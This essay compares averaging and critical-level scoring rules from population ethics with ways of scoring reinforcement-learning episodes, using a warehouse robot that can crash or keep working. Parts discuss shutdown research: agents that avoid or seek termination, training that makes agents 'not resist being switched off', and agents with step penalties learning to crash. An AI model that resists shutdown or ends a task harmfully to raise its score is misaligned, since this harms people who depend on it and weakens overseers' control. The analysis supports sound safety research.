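# The sadistic conclusion applied to an agent's time-steps: how averaging and critical-level rules rank the ways an episode can end

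## From adding people to adding time-steps

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its theories have to explain how the goodness of a population depends on both how well its members live and how many there are. One standard test of such a theory is whether it implies the sadistic conclusion, the claim that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones.

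The same arithmetic arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, chooses an action at each time-step and receives a numerical reward. A designer may score a run by its average reward, or may subtract a fixed amount from every reward before adding them up. Under either method, a short and very bad ending can score higher than a long and mildly good one.

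### The sadistic conclusion

*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) introduced the term "sadistic conclusion" in discussing theories that rank populations solely by their members' welfare. Welfare is how good a life is for the person living it, and it is positive if the life is worth living and negative if the life is worse than neutral. A theory implies the sadistic conclusion if it implies that "it can be better to add people with negative welfare rather than positive welfare" when neither addition affects the people already there.

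The formal version uses three groups of people. The original people, O, exist whichever option one picks. P and N each contain at least one person. Everyone in P has positive welfare, and everyone in N has negative welfare. A theory implies the sadistic conclusion if, for even one choice of O, P and N, it ranks O together with N above O together with P. P and N may differ in size, and O may be empty.

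Arrhenius's first example concerns a theory of the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which multiplies a population's average welfare by a factor that grows with population size, but ever more slowly. If one person exists with a welfare of 100, then on one setting of Ng's factor, adding two people at +1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. Plain averaging also ranks the second addition higher. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, starts from ten people at 10 and adds either a hundred people at +1 or one person at −1. The average falls to about 1.8 in the first case and only to 9 in the second, so averaging ranks adding one life not worth living above adding a hundred lives worth living.

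This is hard to accept because the original ten fare equally well either way, so nobody can defend adding the unhappy life as a way to help someone else. Arrhenius accordingly holds that an acceptable theory should avoid the sadistic conclusion. He then proves that no theory of the kind he studies can meet this condition together with five others that look just as reasonable. Every such theory must therefore violate at least one of the six, and implying the sadistic conclusion is one way to do so.

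Arrhenius mentions that Erik Carlson had questioned whether the sadistic conclusion is unacceptable, and Sakamoto concedes that the usual condition against it may seem too strong, since it applies even when the choice is between a large crowd of barely good lives and one life only slightly below neutral. Arrhenius's later paper, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), needs only a weaker condition, which says that for some number of lives at some negative level, adding them is never better than adding people with positive welfare. A theory could satisfy this and still favour the slightly bad life over the crowd. Averaging fails even the weaker condition, because in a large enough happy population any given set of terrible lives hardly changes the average, while enough barely good lives lower it towards zero.

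*The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) defines the sadistic conclusion differently. It leaves out the original people and compares a population in which everyone is below neutral with a larger one in which everyone is above it. The paper correctly concludes that averaging avoids the sadistic conclusion under this definition, because a population of good lives always has a higher average than a population of bad ones. The problem with averaging arises only when there are already people to include in the average. Arrhenius's version is therefore the relevant one for an agent that is partway through a run and has already received rewards.

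### Three rules for scoring a population

Let a population have n members with welfare levels w₁ to wₙ. The total rule scores it by the sum:

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The averaging rule divides that sum by n. The critical-level rule picks a fixed positive number c, the critical level, and subtracts it from each person's welfare before summing:

(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

As *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows in its formulas, this equals the total minus c times the population size, or the population size times the amount by which the average exceeds c.

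Philosophers took up the second and third rules mainly because the first, the total rule, implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one, much larger, in which every life is barely worth living. In Sakamoto's example, the total rule ranks a hundred and one people at 1 above ten people at 10, because the totals are 101 and 100. Averaging avoids the repugnant conclusion, and so does a positive critical level, because lives that are good but below c then count as a loss.

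No critical level c lets the critical-level rule avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) state that the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if c is positive, and avoids the sadistic conclusion if and only if c is zero, which makes it the total rule. Their main theorem extends the conflict to a much wider class of rules, subject to a mild condition on how the rules treat inequality in very large populations.

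The three rules differ in their break-even level, the welfare at which an extra person leaves the score unchanged. This level is zero under the total rule, c under the critical-level rule, and the existing average under averaging. When the break-even level is positive, adding a person whose life is good but whose welfare is below that level lowers the score.

### Replacing people with steps

In reinforcement learning, a time-step, or step, is one round in which the agent acts and receives a reward. An episode is one run of the agent from start to termination, such as a game or a trip through a maze. An episode's sequence of steps is its trajectory, and the number of steps is the trajectory's length.

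All three rules carry over once a step takes the place of a person, the reward for the step takes the place of that person's welfare, and length takes the place of population size. The total rule then scores a trajectory by the sum of its rewards. The averaging rule divides that sum by the length, and the critical-level rule subtracts c from every reward before summing. (Many practical systems also discount rewards that arrive later; the rules here give every step equal weight.)

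The original people correspond to the opening, the steps that two trajectories share before they diverge. The counterpart of the sadistic conclusion, which we can call a sadistic verdict, is a ranking that places an opening followed only by bad steps above the same opening followed only by good steps. Arrhenius wrote about populations of lives and did not apply his argument to time-steps, but the mathematics transfers because his definition depends only on how many lives there are and how good each one is. This does not settle whether the moral objection also transfers.

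Applying these rules to time-steps also removes population ethics' distinction between shortening a life and reducing the number of people. Blackorby and Donaldson, who devised the critical-level rule in 1984, insist in their later work with Bossert on measuring welfare over whole lives, so that killing someone shortens a life but leaves the number of people unchanged. Blackorby and colleagues warn that averaging within a single period would recommend painlessly killing anyone whose welfare was below the average, as long as nobody else was affected. When the units are an agent's time-steps, ending the episode sooner reduces the number of units the rule counts.

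The three rules can disagree only about trajectories of different lengths. If two trajectories both have n steps, dividing both totals by n, or subtracting cn from both, cannot change which is larger. One line of work on agents that do not resist being switched off removes comparisons between trajectories of different lengths. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues, building on a proposal by Thornley, train agents to have a preference between two trajectories only if both have the same length. The proposal is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfied it would never rank a short bad ending above a longer good one, but it would not rank the good one higher either.

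### Why zero has to mean something

The terms "good step" and "bad step" make sense only if some level of reward is neither good nor bad. Population ethics likewise relies on the idea of a neutral life. For Arrhenius (2000), a life has neutral welfare if it is as good as a life with no good or bad components. Bossert and colleagues call a life neutral if the person leading it finds it neither better nor worse than a life without any experiences. Both papers can leave open what exactly makes a life go well, because they need only the cut-off between good and bad lives.

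Arrhenius's 2011 paper is a closer model for steps, because it begins with the parts of a life. It counts a component as neutral if the life with it is just as good for the person as the life without it. A neutral step could likewise be defined as one that makes an episode neither better nor worse, as long as the episode's score isn't used to judge this. If it were, a step would count as neutral under averaging when it equalled the current average, and under the critical-level rule when it equalled c. A step at +1 could then count as "bad", and relabelling would remove every sadistic verdict. One therefore has to settle what a neutral step is before choosing a rule, by looking at what happens in the step itself. In what follows, a neutral step is worth zero, good steps are worth more than zero and bad steps less.

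Reward signals in real systems often have no such zero built in. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly may give it −1 for every step until it escapes. The designer chose the penalty to encourage speed, and it need not mean that anything bad happens during those steps.

When every episode has the same length, adding a constant k to each reward doesn't change the ranking, because it raises every total by k times that length. Once the agent can affect how long the episode lasts, the constant can change the ranking. Three steps at +1 have a total of 3, which is better than stopping before the first step for a total of 0. If we subtract 2 from each reward, the three steps have a total of −3, and stopping at once is better.

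Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general result of this kind for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no observations or rewards and takes no actions. For an agent that maximises expected reward, they show that dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state in which every reward is zero. So if rewards are never negative and some other action offers a positive return, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Shifting the range of rewards down to between −1 and 0 is enough to turn the first agent into the second. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), a later paper on shutdown, describes the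 second kind of agent as fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down instead of doing its job.

The critical-level rule is a downward shift of this kind, by c. It changes how much each step adds to or subtracts from an episode's value, but not how good or bad the step itself is.

### The running example

Suppose a warehouse robot has made ten useful deliveries, each taking one time-step and worth +8. It can end the episode immediately or continue to one of two endings. In ending A, it drives into a shelf, which adds one step worth −10 and terminates the run. In ending B, it does small tidying jobs for 20 steps, each worth +1, and then the run ends.

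| Option after the opening | Steps added | Length of trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | none | 10 | 80 |
| Ending A | 1 step at −10 | 11 | 70 |
| Ending B | 20 steps at +1 | 30 | 100 |

The total rule ranks ending B first, stopping now second and ending A last. It would not produce a sadistic verdict with different numbers either. Whatever the opening, adding only good steps gives a higher total than stopping now, and adding only bad steps gives a lower one.

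## Averaging the steps of an episode

The averaging rule reverses the order of the robot's two endings. Stopping now leaves its average at 8. Ending A, the crash, lowers it to 70/11, or 6.36, and ending B, the twenty tidying jobs, lowers it to 100/30, or 3.33. The rule therefore ranks stopping first, crashing second and tidying last, and ranking the crash above the tidying is an instance of the sadistic conclusion.

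Four jobs, rather than twenty, are enough to get this result. After three, the average is 6.38, slightly higher than after the crash. A fourth lowers it to 6, and from then on the crash ranks higher.

### The condition for a sadistic verdict

Suppose the opening has n steps with a mean value of m. One ending adds k bad steps, each worth −a, and the other adds l good steps, each worth b, where a and b are positive. The averaging rule gives a sadistic verdict when

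(nm − ka)/(n + k) > (nm + lb)/(n + l)

Subtracting m from both sides and rearranging gives an equivalent condition that is easier to interpret:

k(m + a)/(n + k) < l(m − b)/(n + l)

The left side is how much the bad ending lowers the average, and the right side is how much the good ending lowers it. Each is the new steps' share of the finished trajectory multiplied by how far each new step falls below the opening's mean. The crash is 18 below the mean of the deliveries but makes up only one eleventh of the trajectory, so it lowers the average by 1.64. Each tidying job is only 7 below the mean, but the twenty jobs make up two thirds of the trajectory, so they lower the average by 4.67.

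As the number of good steps, l, grows, they make up nearly all of the trajectory and its average approaches b. So if the average after the bad ending, L, is still above b, enough good steps will produce an average below L. Any l greater than n(m − L)/(L − b) is enough. For the robot this threshold is about 3.05, so it takes four tidying jobs to bring the average below L.

Under the average rule, an ending much worse than the robot's crash can still rank above tidying. A single step at −43 ranks above twenty tidying jobs. A step at −68 leaves the average at 1.09, but 761 tidying jobs would bring it lower than that. After a longer good opening, an even worse step can rank above tidying. After 1,000 deliveries at +8, a step at −1,000 leaves the average at 6.99, and 169 tidying jobs are enough to bring it below that. The total rule ranks the tidying higher, because the total is 8,169 with the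 tidying and 7,000 with the bad step.

The crash can also rank higher when the good steps are far from trivial. If ending B consisted of forty-six further deliveries worth +6 each, nearly as good as the first ten, they would lower the average to just under 6.36, and the crash would rank higher. Arrhenius makes the same point about large populations under Ng's theory, where adding many people with very high welfare can be worse than adding a few with very negative welfare, because the many are slightly worse off than the people already there.

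Stopping comes first in the robot's ranking because every available step, good or bad, is worth less than the average delivery. McMahan, in *Problems of Population Theory*, noticed in 1981 what this would mean for a single life. If one averaged over a person's years, and the remaining years were going to be a little less good than the earlier ones, it would be better for the life to end now. McMahan thought this unacceptable and assumed that people who average across a population would still add up the good within each life. A rule that averages the steps of an episode gives up that protection, because it does to the episode what McMahan refused to do to a life. (An average over many repeated episodes is a different calculation, since ending one episode lets the next begin.)

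### After a bad opening

The averaging rule can also produce a sadistic verdict when the opening is bad. Suppose the robot has spent ten steps jammed against a pallet, each worth −5. It can now take twenty steps at −1, limping back to its charger, or one step at +10, completing an urgent delivery. The twenty bad steps bring the average to −70/30, or −2.33, and the delivery brings it to −40/11, or −3.64. So the averaging rule ranks twenty bad steps above one very good one, even though the bad steps give the episode a lower total, −70 rather than −40.

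Both endings raise the average here. The bad steps raise it because they are less bad than the opening, and they raise it more than the delivery does because there are more of them. Averaging can therefore rank many mildly bad steps above a few very good ones when the opening is bad, and it could rank a few very bad steps above many mildly good ones if the opening were good. In this example, six steps at −1 would be enough to outrank the delivery. To outrank all twenty, the delivery would have to be worth more than 24.3, or the robot would have to make three deliveries at +10.

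Averaging also ranks the twenty bad steps above stopping, which leaves the average at −5. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used a case with this structure, called Hell Three, to argue against averaging over people. Most people in it have lives much worse than nothing, because sadistic tyrants make them suffer, and they cannot kill themselves. The tyrants truthfully tell them that any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. These children would raise the average quality of life, so averaging implies that people ought to have them, even though the children's lives would also be much worse than nothing.

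Arrhenius quotes Hell Three in a footnote as a problem for Ng's theory, which behaves like averaging when populations are large. He uses it to support what he calls the Negative Mere Addition Principle: adding people with negative welfare, without affecting anyone else, makes a population worse. Averaging violates this principle in Hell Three, but the case is not an example of the sadistic conclusion because it compares having miserable children with having none. The jammed robot's choice both violates the principle and is an example of the sadistic conclusion. For an agent that someone is trying to switch off, the violation matters even without the sadistic conclusion, because after a bad opening even further bad steps can improve the score.

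Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, defends averaging against several objections but thinks the most decisive ones involve lives not worth living. In his example, one person has a welfare of −10, and adding many people at −9 raises the average. Averaging therefore counts the addition as an improvement, which he calls absurd. He considers a repair that ranks any population with a negative average below any population whose average is zero or higher. It compares two populations by their totals if both averages are negative, and by their averages if neither is.

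Applied to steps, this repair removes every sadistic verdict after a bad opening. Adding more bad steps always leaves the average negative. Adding good steps either raises the average to zero or above, or leaves it negative with a higher total, and the good steps rank higher in both cases. But the repair doesn't change the ranking for the original robot. Its average is 6.36 with the crash and 3.33 with the tidying, and because both are positive, the crash still ranks higher. Nebel acknowledges that his repaired theory still implies the sadistic conclusion.

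### How the past changes the ranking

Without an opening, the verdict disappears, as it does for populations with no original people. Averaging still ignores length, as another of Parfit's examples shows. In one hell, ten people suffer agony for fifty years, and in another, ten million people suffer equally intense agony for a day less. Averaging ranks the first hell as worse, although the second contains nearly a million times as much suffering. Likewise, it would rank a million steps at −9.9 above a single step at −10.

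The quality of an episode's opening can decide which ending ranks higher. If each of the ten deliveries was worth +2, the crash gives an average of 0.91 and the tidying gives 1.33, so the tidying ranks higher. If each was worth +3, the averages are 1.82 and 1.67, so the crash ranks higher. The ranking switches at about +2.74 per delivery. The endings are the same in both cases, and the robot can no longer change its deliveries, yet averaging favors the crash more as the value of those deliveries rises.

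*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) calls a theory non-separable if the choice between two additions to a population can depend on facts about the people already there. Averaging is non-separable. The total rule and the critical-level rule are separable, because the episode's opening adds the same amount to each option's score and so doesn't affect the ranking. An agent using either of these rules could lose all record of its past and still rank the available endings the same way.

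An agent that averages can't do this. If the robot loses its log after the tenth delivery and treats the next step as its first, ending A has an average of −10 and ending B has an average of +1. It would then abandon a plan to crash and start tidying. Losing only part of the log can have the same effect:

| Deliveries included in the average | Ending A | Ending B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
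| 10 | 6.36 | 3.33 | A |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.64 | A |
| 1 | −1.00 | 1.33 | B |
| 0 | −10.00 | 1.00 | B |

The plan can also change when the robot's memory is perfect. Suppose the robot always averages only over the steps still to come, and it must choose between the two endings and cannot stop instead. Before the first delivery, the average includes all ten deliveries, so the robot plans to make them and then crash. Each completed delivery drops out of the average. After the ninth, only one is left, and tidying up ranks above crashing, so the robot makes its last delivery and tidies up. Its finished trajectory has an average of 3.33, lower than that of the plan it gave up.

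McMahan found a similar reversal in population ethics. Suppose we can add either 100,000 people at welfare level 5 or 1,000 people at level 50, and we know of 10,000 existing people, all at level 1. The larger group would bring the average to 4.64 and the smaller group would bring it to 5.45, so averaging favours the smaller group. Then we discover records of a million people from the recent past, also at level 1. If we include them, the larger group would bring the average to 1.36 and the smaller group only to 1.05, so averaging now favours the larger group, even though we have learned nothing new about anyone our choice will affect. The smaller group raised the average more at first because its members, at level 50, would have made up about 9% of the population. With the past people included, they would make up only about 0.1%.

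### The ancient Egyptians

McMahan concluded that if averaging covers everyone who ever lives, whether someone should have a child now depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. He saw no reason why it should. Parfit's version of the objection, which is the best known, uses ancient Egypt. If the ancient Egyptians had very good lives, a child born today is more likely to lower the average, so having the child is more likely to be bad. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children."

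Parfit argues that leaving past people out of the average only moves the problem into the future. He imagines a disease that makes nearly everyone sterile, with only enough antidote for the French, who have the best lives. The other nations die out, and the French end up slightly worse off than they would have been. Yet the average over present and future people is higher, because billions of people whose lives would have been good, but less good than those of the French, never exist. The robot that averages over its remaining steps has the same problem before its first delivery, when the ten good deliveries ahead of it are enough to make the crash rank higher.

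Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, proposes a different change. He divides time into periods, such as years, takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, and adds these averages. The welfare of the ancient Egyptians then affects only the averages for their own periods. Grill acknowledges that this does not avoid what he calls Sadism, the implication that it can be good to start lives that are not worth living.

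Applied to steps, his method would split an episode into blocks, average each block and add up the results. The ranking then depends on the length of the blocks. With blocks of ten steps, the deliveries fill the first block. The crash episode scores 8 − 10, or −2, and the tidying episode scores 8 + 1 + 1, or 10, so the sadistic verdict disappears. With blocks of twenty, the crash falls in the same block as the deliveries, and that episode scores 6.36. In the other episode, half of the tidying falls in the same block as the deliveries, which lowers the block's average to 4.5. The other half adds 1, for a score of 5.5, so the crash ranks higher again. A designer would need a reason beyond the values of the steps for choosing one block length over the other.

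Tarsney and colleagues argue that Grill's proposal avoids only the literal version of the objection. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider how well the Egyptians of her own time were doing, although she could have no contact with them. They also show that, unlike ordinary averaging, the proposal can give a higher score when the same people are all worse off. Suppose two people with welfare 31 and 21 are born in the first period, and one person with welfare 11 is born in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and all three people are worse off by 1, the averages are 30 and 15, which add up to 45. The same problem would arise for a robot if the blocks followed its tasks, because it could raise its score by moving a step from one task to another. Blocks with a fixed number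 of steps would avoid this, because two trajectories of the same length always have the same number of steps in each block.

Nebel keeps the overall average as a measure of how good an outcome is, but suggests that when we decide what to do, we should ignore people whose welfare our choice won't affect. The Egyptians then have no bearing on whether to have children, even if they still affect which outcome is better. He agrees with Erik Carlson that the objection is strongest as a claim about what we ought to do. For a robot that has finished its deliveries, ignoring what the choice can't affect means averaging over only the remaining steps, which ranks the tidying above the crash.

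The reply has a consequence that Nebel accepts as undesirable but not implausible. His principle permits us to add many people at level 1 to a group at level 100, because the original group is unaffected. If the average is then below 2 and we can change the outcome so that everyone is at level 2, the principle requires us to do so. A permissible choice followed by a required one has left us with a worse outcome than the one we started with. The robot that changes its plan after the ninth delivery ends up in a similar position.

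The reply also fails if the choice affects the steps it was supposed to exclude at all. Suppose the robot has to choose its ending before it starts, and choosing to tidy lets it plan a better route, so that each delivery is worth +9 instead of +8. The robot can't ignore the deliveries, because their value now depends on its choice. Tidying improves the deliveries and adds only good steps, but its average is 110/30, or 3.67, still well below the 6.36 for crashing. Nebel gives a parallel example with people, in which slightly benefiting the original person brings that person back into the average and restores the sadistic conclusion.

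One might instead accept that the past matters because the steps of a single episode belong together in a way that a modern child and the ancient Egyptians do not, but averaging doesn't capture this reason. Tarsney and colleagues allow that some dependence on other people is reasonable. For example, it may matter if a child would be much worse off than everyone else in its community. Similarly, an accident at the end of a successful run might seem to spoil it. But under averaging, the only facts about the opening that affect the score are its length and its mean. Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* points out that views that average well-being over time ignore the order of events. If the robot crashed on its first step and then made ten perfect deliveries, its average would also be 6.36.

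## Subtracting a critical level from every step

With a critical level of 2, each of the robot's ten deliveries counts for 6 instead of 8, so stopping after them scores 60. Crashing after the deliveries counts for −12, which lowers the score to 48. If the robot tidies instead, each job is worth +1 but counts for −1, so twenty jobs lower the score to 40. The critical-level rule therefore ranks stopping first, crashing second and tidying last, as averaging does. However, it takes more tidying to rank below the crash. Twelve jobs tie with it at 48 and thirteen score 47, while under averaging four are enough.

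### From people below the level to steps below it

Arrhenius shows that the critical-level rule implies the sadistic conclusion by starting with one person whose welfare is well above the critical level and comparing two groups we could add. One group has positive welfare below the critical level, and the other has negative welfare. Adding either group lowers the score by the number of people added multiplied by each person's shortfall from the critical level. An unhappy person has a larger shortfall than a happy one, but if the happy group is large enough, its total shortfall is greater. The rule then ranks adding the unhappy people higher.

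The same reasoning works for steps. A bad ending of k steps, each worth −a, lowers the score by k(c + a). A good ending of l steps, each worth b, lowers it by l(c − b) if b is less than c. The rule gives a sadistic verdict when

k(c + a) < l(c − b)

For the robot, the two sides of the inequality are 12 and 20. It can hold only if the good ending has more steps than the bad one, because every bad step is further below c than any good step. Averaging doesn't have this limit. After a bad opening, it ranked twenty bad steps above a single very good one.

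Whether the robot's crash outranks twenty tidying jobs depends on the critical level:

| Critical level | Stop now | Ending A (crash) | Ending B (tidying) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 100 | B, stop, A |
| 1 | 70 | 59 | 70 | stop and B level, then A |
| 1.5 | 65 | 53.5 | 55 | stop, B, A |
| 2 | 60 | 48 | 40 | stop, A, B |

The crash ranks above the tidying once c exceeds about 1.58. At 1.5, stopping already ranks above tidying, but the crash still comes last. Any c above 1 gives each job a negative score, so a long enough spell of tidying would rank below the crash. If c were 1.1, a job would count for −0.1 and the crash for −11.1, so the crash would rank above 112 jobs.

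The critical-level rule penalises fewer good endings than averaging does. Averaging ranked forty-six further deliveries, each worth +6, below the crash. When c is 2, each of those deliveries adds 4 to the score, and only good steps worth less than 2 lower it.

For those steps, however, the verdicts can be more extreme. Tidying at +1 can never bring an average below +1. If the robot followed its ten deliveries with a step at −1,000, its average would fall to about −84, and averaging would rank that below any amount of tidying. The critical-level rule scores the same step at −1,002 and 1,003 tidying jobs at −1,003, so it ranks the tidying lower.

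The rule does better than averaging after a bad opening. The jammed robot gains 8 by making the urgent delivery, gains nothing by stopping and loses 60 by limping back to its charger. If c is zero or higher, a bad step always lowers the score, so a case like Hell Three cannot arise. Blackorby and colleagues treat this as a requirement on any acceptable rule and reject averaging for failing it.

### The opening cancels out

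The critical-level rule is separable, so the inequality doesn't depend on the opening's length or mean. If each delivery were worth only +2, the ranking under averaging would reverse, but under the critical-level rule the crash would still reduce the total by 12 and the tidying by 20.

Blackorby and colleagues present this as an advantage, and illustrate it with a parent who has a disabled child. If the parent spends extra resources on the child, the parent's lifetime welfare is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that one, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. Euclid is long dead, so his lifetime welfare is the same in both cases. Averaging favours helping the first child if Euclid's welfare was 4, and having the second if it was −10. The critical-level rule favours helping the first child whenever c is above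 1, whatever Euclid's welfare was and even if he had never existed.

Few other rules have this property. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) use an axiom they call independence of the utilities of the dead to single out the family of critical-level rules. This family includes the total rule, whose critical level is zero, and versions that transform each person's welfare before adding it up, for example to give more weight to the badly off.

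Their 2001 paper explains why the critical level has to be constant. Suppose that adding a person at some welfare level leaves one population exactly as good as before. If the people already there can't affect the comparison, then adding a person at that level must leave every other population exactly as good as before too. So a designer who wants an agent's past steps to be irrelevant, and who accepts the paper's other axioms, has little left to choose except the value of c. One of those axioms is that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. Applied to steps, it means that their order doesn't matter.

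### When every step is bad

The opening cancels out, so we can leave it out. An episode with a single step at −10 scores −12, and one with thirteen steps at +1 scores −13. The critical-level rule thus ranks an episode whose only step is bad above a longer one whose steps are all good. Averaging never does this, and here the averages are −10 and +1.

The version for people, which Arrhenius calls the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, is that for any population in which everyone has negative welfare, there is a worse one in which everyone has positive welfare. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, with a critical level of 30, one person at −30 scores −60 and four people at 10 score −80. The same is true of steps, because any trajectory of bad steps has a finite negative score and a long enough run of steps at +1 has a lower one. With a critical level of 2, a hundred steps at −10 score −1,200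 and 1,201 steps at +1 score −1,201.

Cato and Ishida (2022) note in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels* that the original and strong versions of the sadistic conclusion are equivalent for any rule that ignores the existence of unaffected people. A critical-level rule gives the same verdict even when the episode has no opening, so the verdict can't be explained by the contrast between an excellent opening and a mediocre ending, as it could be under averaging.

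Arrhenius also raises an objection that involves no bad lives. Suppose everyone in a population has the same positive welfare, below the critical level. We then raise them all to a higher level, still below the critical level, and add more people at that level. Total and average welfare both rise, but the critical-level score can fall. With c at 2, ten steps at +1 score −10 and thirty steps at +1.5 score −15, so the rule ranks the second trajectory lower even though it is longer and every step in it is better.

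The rule also lets a tiny difference between steps have a large effect when they fall on opposite sides of c. Thornley (2022), who also proposed POST, objects in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that two lives could differ by no more than the pain of a hangnail and still fall on opposite sides of the critical level. Any number of lives just above the level would then be better than any number just below it. With c at 2, 6,001 steps at 2.01 score 60.01 and outrank the ten excellent deliveries, while 1,201 steps at 1.99 score −12.01 and rank below the crash. Thornley's objection also applies to the total rule, but there the break comes at zero, which is the line between good steps and bad ones. With c at 2, steps just above and just below the break are all good, and a designer who set c by guesswork would have little reason to trust where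 the break falls.

### Step costs, lower rewards and unused time

Designers can end up using the critical-level rule without having heard of it, commonly by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward at every step. If the robot loses 2 per step, perhaps to save its battery or discourage dawdling, a tidying job worth +1 scores −1, as it does with a critical level of 2. Agents trained with such penalties have sometimes learned to crash.

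Lowering every reward by 2 produces the same numbers, provided that the time after termination still counts as zero. If the designer instead set a time limit and, after an early termination, recorded −2 for every step up to the limit, all the trajectories would have the same length and the shift would not affect their ranking.

A time limit can also bring in a critical level without any subtraction. Suppose each episode has room for H steps and the designer credits every unused step with c. A trajectory that uses n steps then scores

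(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + (H − n)c

The credit (H − n)c equals Hc minus nc. If we take the nc out of the rewards, one c from each, the score becomes

(r₁ − c) + (r₂ − c) + … + (rₙ − c) + Hc

The last term is the same for every trajectory, so it cannot affect the ranking, and the rest is the critical-level rule. With a limit of 30 steps and a credit of 2, the robot scores 80 + 40 = 120 by stopping, 70 + 38 = 108 by crashing and 100 by tidying. Subtracting 60 from each gives 60, 48 and 40, the scores at the start of this section.

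The equivalence also holds when outcomes are uncertain, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's score adds it to every expected score. It holds with discounting too, if the designer discounts the credits at the same rate as the rewards.

This form of the rule makes it easier to judge whether a given c is reasonable, because c has to be the value of an unused step. If the robot is switched off and nothing else happens, an unused step is neutral, so the right credit is zero and anything higher overstates the value of finishing early. But suppose a second robot takes over the floor as soon as the first one finishes, and does work worth 2 per step. The credit then stands for real deliveries, and the crash followed by nineteen steps of the second robot's work has a higher total than the twenty tidying jobs. Ranking it higher is not sadistic here, because the option with the crash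 also contains good steps.

### Seeking and avoiding termination

The agent that Martin and colleagues describe switches from avoiding death to seeking it when its rewards shift downwards, because the value of death stays at 0. That value follows from how the model represents death. The agents in the paper are related to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. In these models, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. The agent's expected reward is a sum over the things it might observe, so the missing probability adds nothing to it.

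Shifting rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 amounts to applying a critical level of 1, the highest reward available. An agent that would have received 0.9 at every step now receives −0.1 and does better by dying. The shift is equivalent to leaving the rewards unchanged and giving a dead agent the maximum reward for every step it misses. With a shift of 0.5, the agent would still prefer to continue if it expected original rewards above 0.5. The paper's two theorems about seeking and avoiding death do not cover this case, because some rewards would be positive and others negative.

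The theorems show that a high enough critical level makes an agent seek an immediate stop, but they do not establish a sadistic verdict. For a sadistic verdict, the way out has to include something bad, like the robot's crash, and the alternative has to be a long enough run of good steps below c. In the model, the agent passes through no bad step on the way to death. Rewards ran from 0 to 1 before the shift, so if zero is neutral, there were no bad steps at all.

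An agent that has to learn about its environment is harder to predict. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI is in an environment that might kill it, its estimate of the probability of dying from the actions it actually takes approaches zero the longer it survives. It can only observe histories in which it did not die, and each step it survives counts as evidence that the environment is safe. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

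Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a designer could use the death-seeking result by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem. The critical-level rule makes this problem more serious, because with a high enough c, even a very harmful way of ending the episode can score higher than continuing.

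### Why its defenders accept the sadistic conclusion

Blackorby and colleagues defend a positive critical level even though they know it implies the sadistic conclusion. They start from a proof that, given some basic axioms, no rule can do all of the following: ignore the welfare of people whom a choice doesn't affect, never count adding a bad life as an improvement, and escape both the repugnant conclusion and the strong form of the sadistic conclusion. They are unwilling to count adding a bad life as an improvement or to accept the repugnant conclusion. This forces a choice between the other two conditions, and they think ignoring unaffected people's welfare matters more than escaping the sadistic conclusion.

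Blackorby and colleagues also argue that the sadistic conclusion is less alarming than it looks. Their argument is about people, but steps illustrate it easily. Suppose an episode has one step at −10, which scores −12 when c is 2. Improving that step to +1 raises the score to −1. Every further step at +1 then lowers the score by 1, so after twelve of them it is −13, below the original −12. Blackorby and colleagues point out that, under the rule, each such addition is already undesirable, so it is no surprise that enough of them outweigh the initial improvement. This shows that the rule is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that adding a good step cannot make an episode worse, because they already disagree with the rule about the first added step.

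Blackorby and colleagues also argue that the troubling comparisons seldom affect what we should choose. They describe a restricted version of their rule that avoids the strong sadistic conclusion. It uses the ordinary critical-level scores for populations whose average is above c, and ranks all of these above populations whose average is c or lower. If at least one available option has an average above c, the restricted and original rules pick the same best option. They conclude that we needn't worry about the sadistic conclusion in such cases.

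That conclusion does not hold for endings that follow a good opening. The robot's trajectory averages 6.36 with the crash and 3.33 with the tidying. Both averages are above 2, so the restricted version gives the two trajectories their ordinary scores of 48 and 40. If the robot cannot stop instead, both versions rank the crash above the tidying.

Blackorby and colleagues add that any rule that avoids both conclusions, and never counts adding a bad life as an improvement, requires information about the long dead that is very hard to get. This is less of a problem for an agent, because its designer can usually log its steps.

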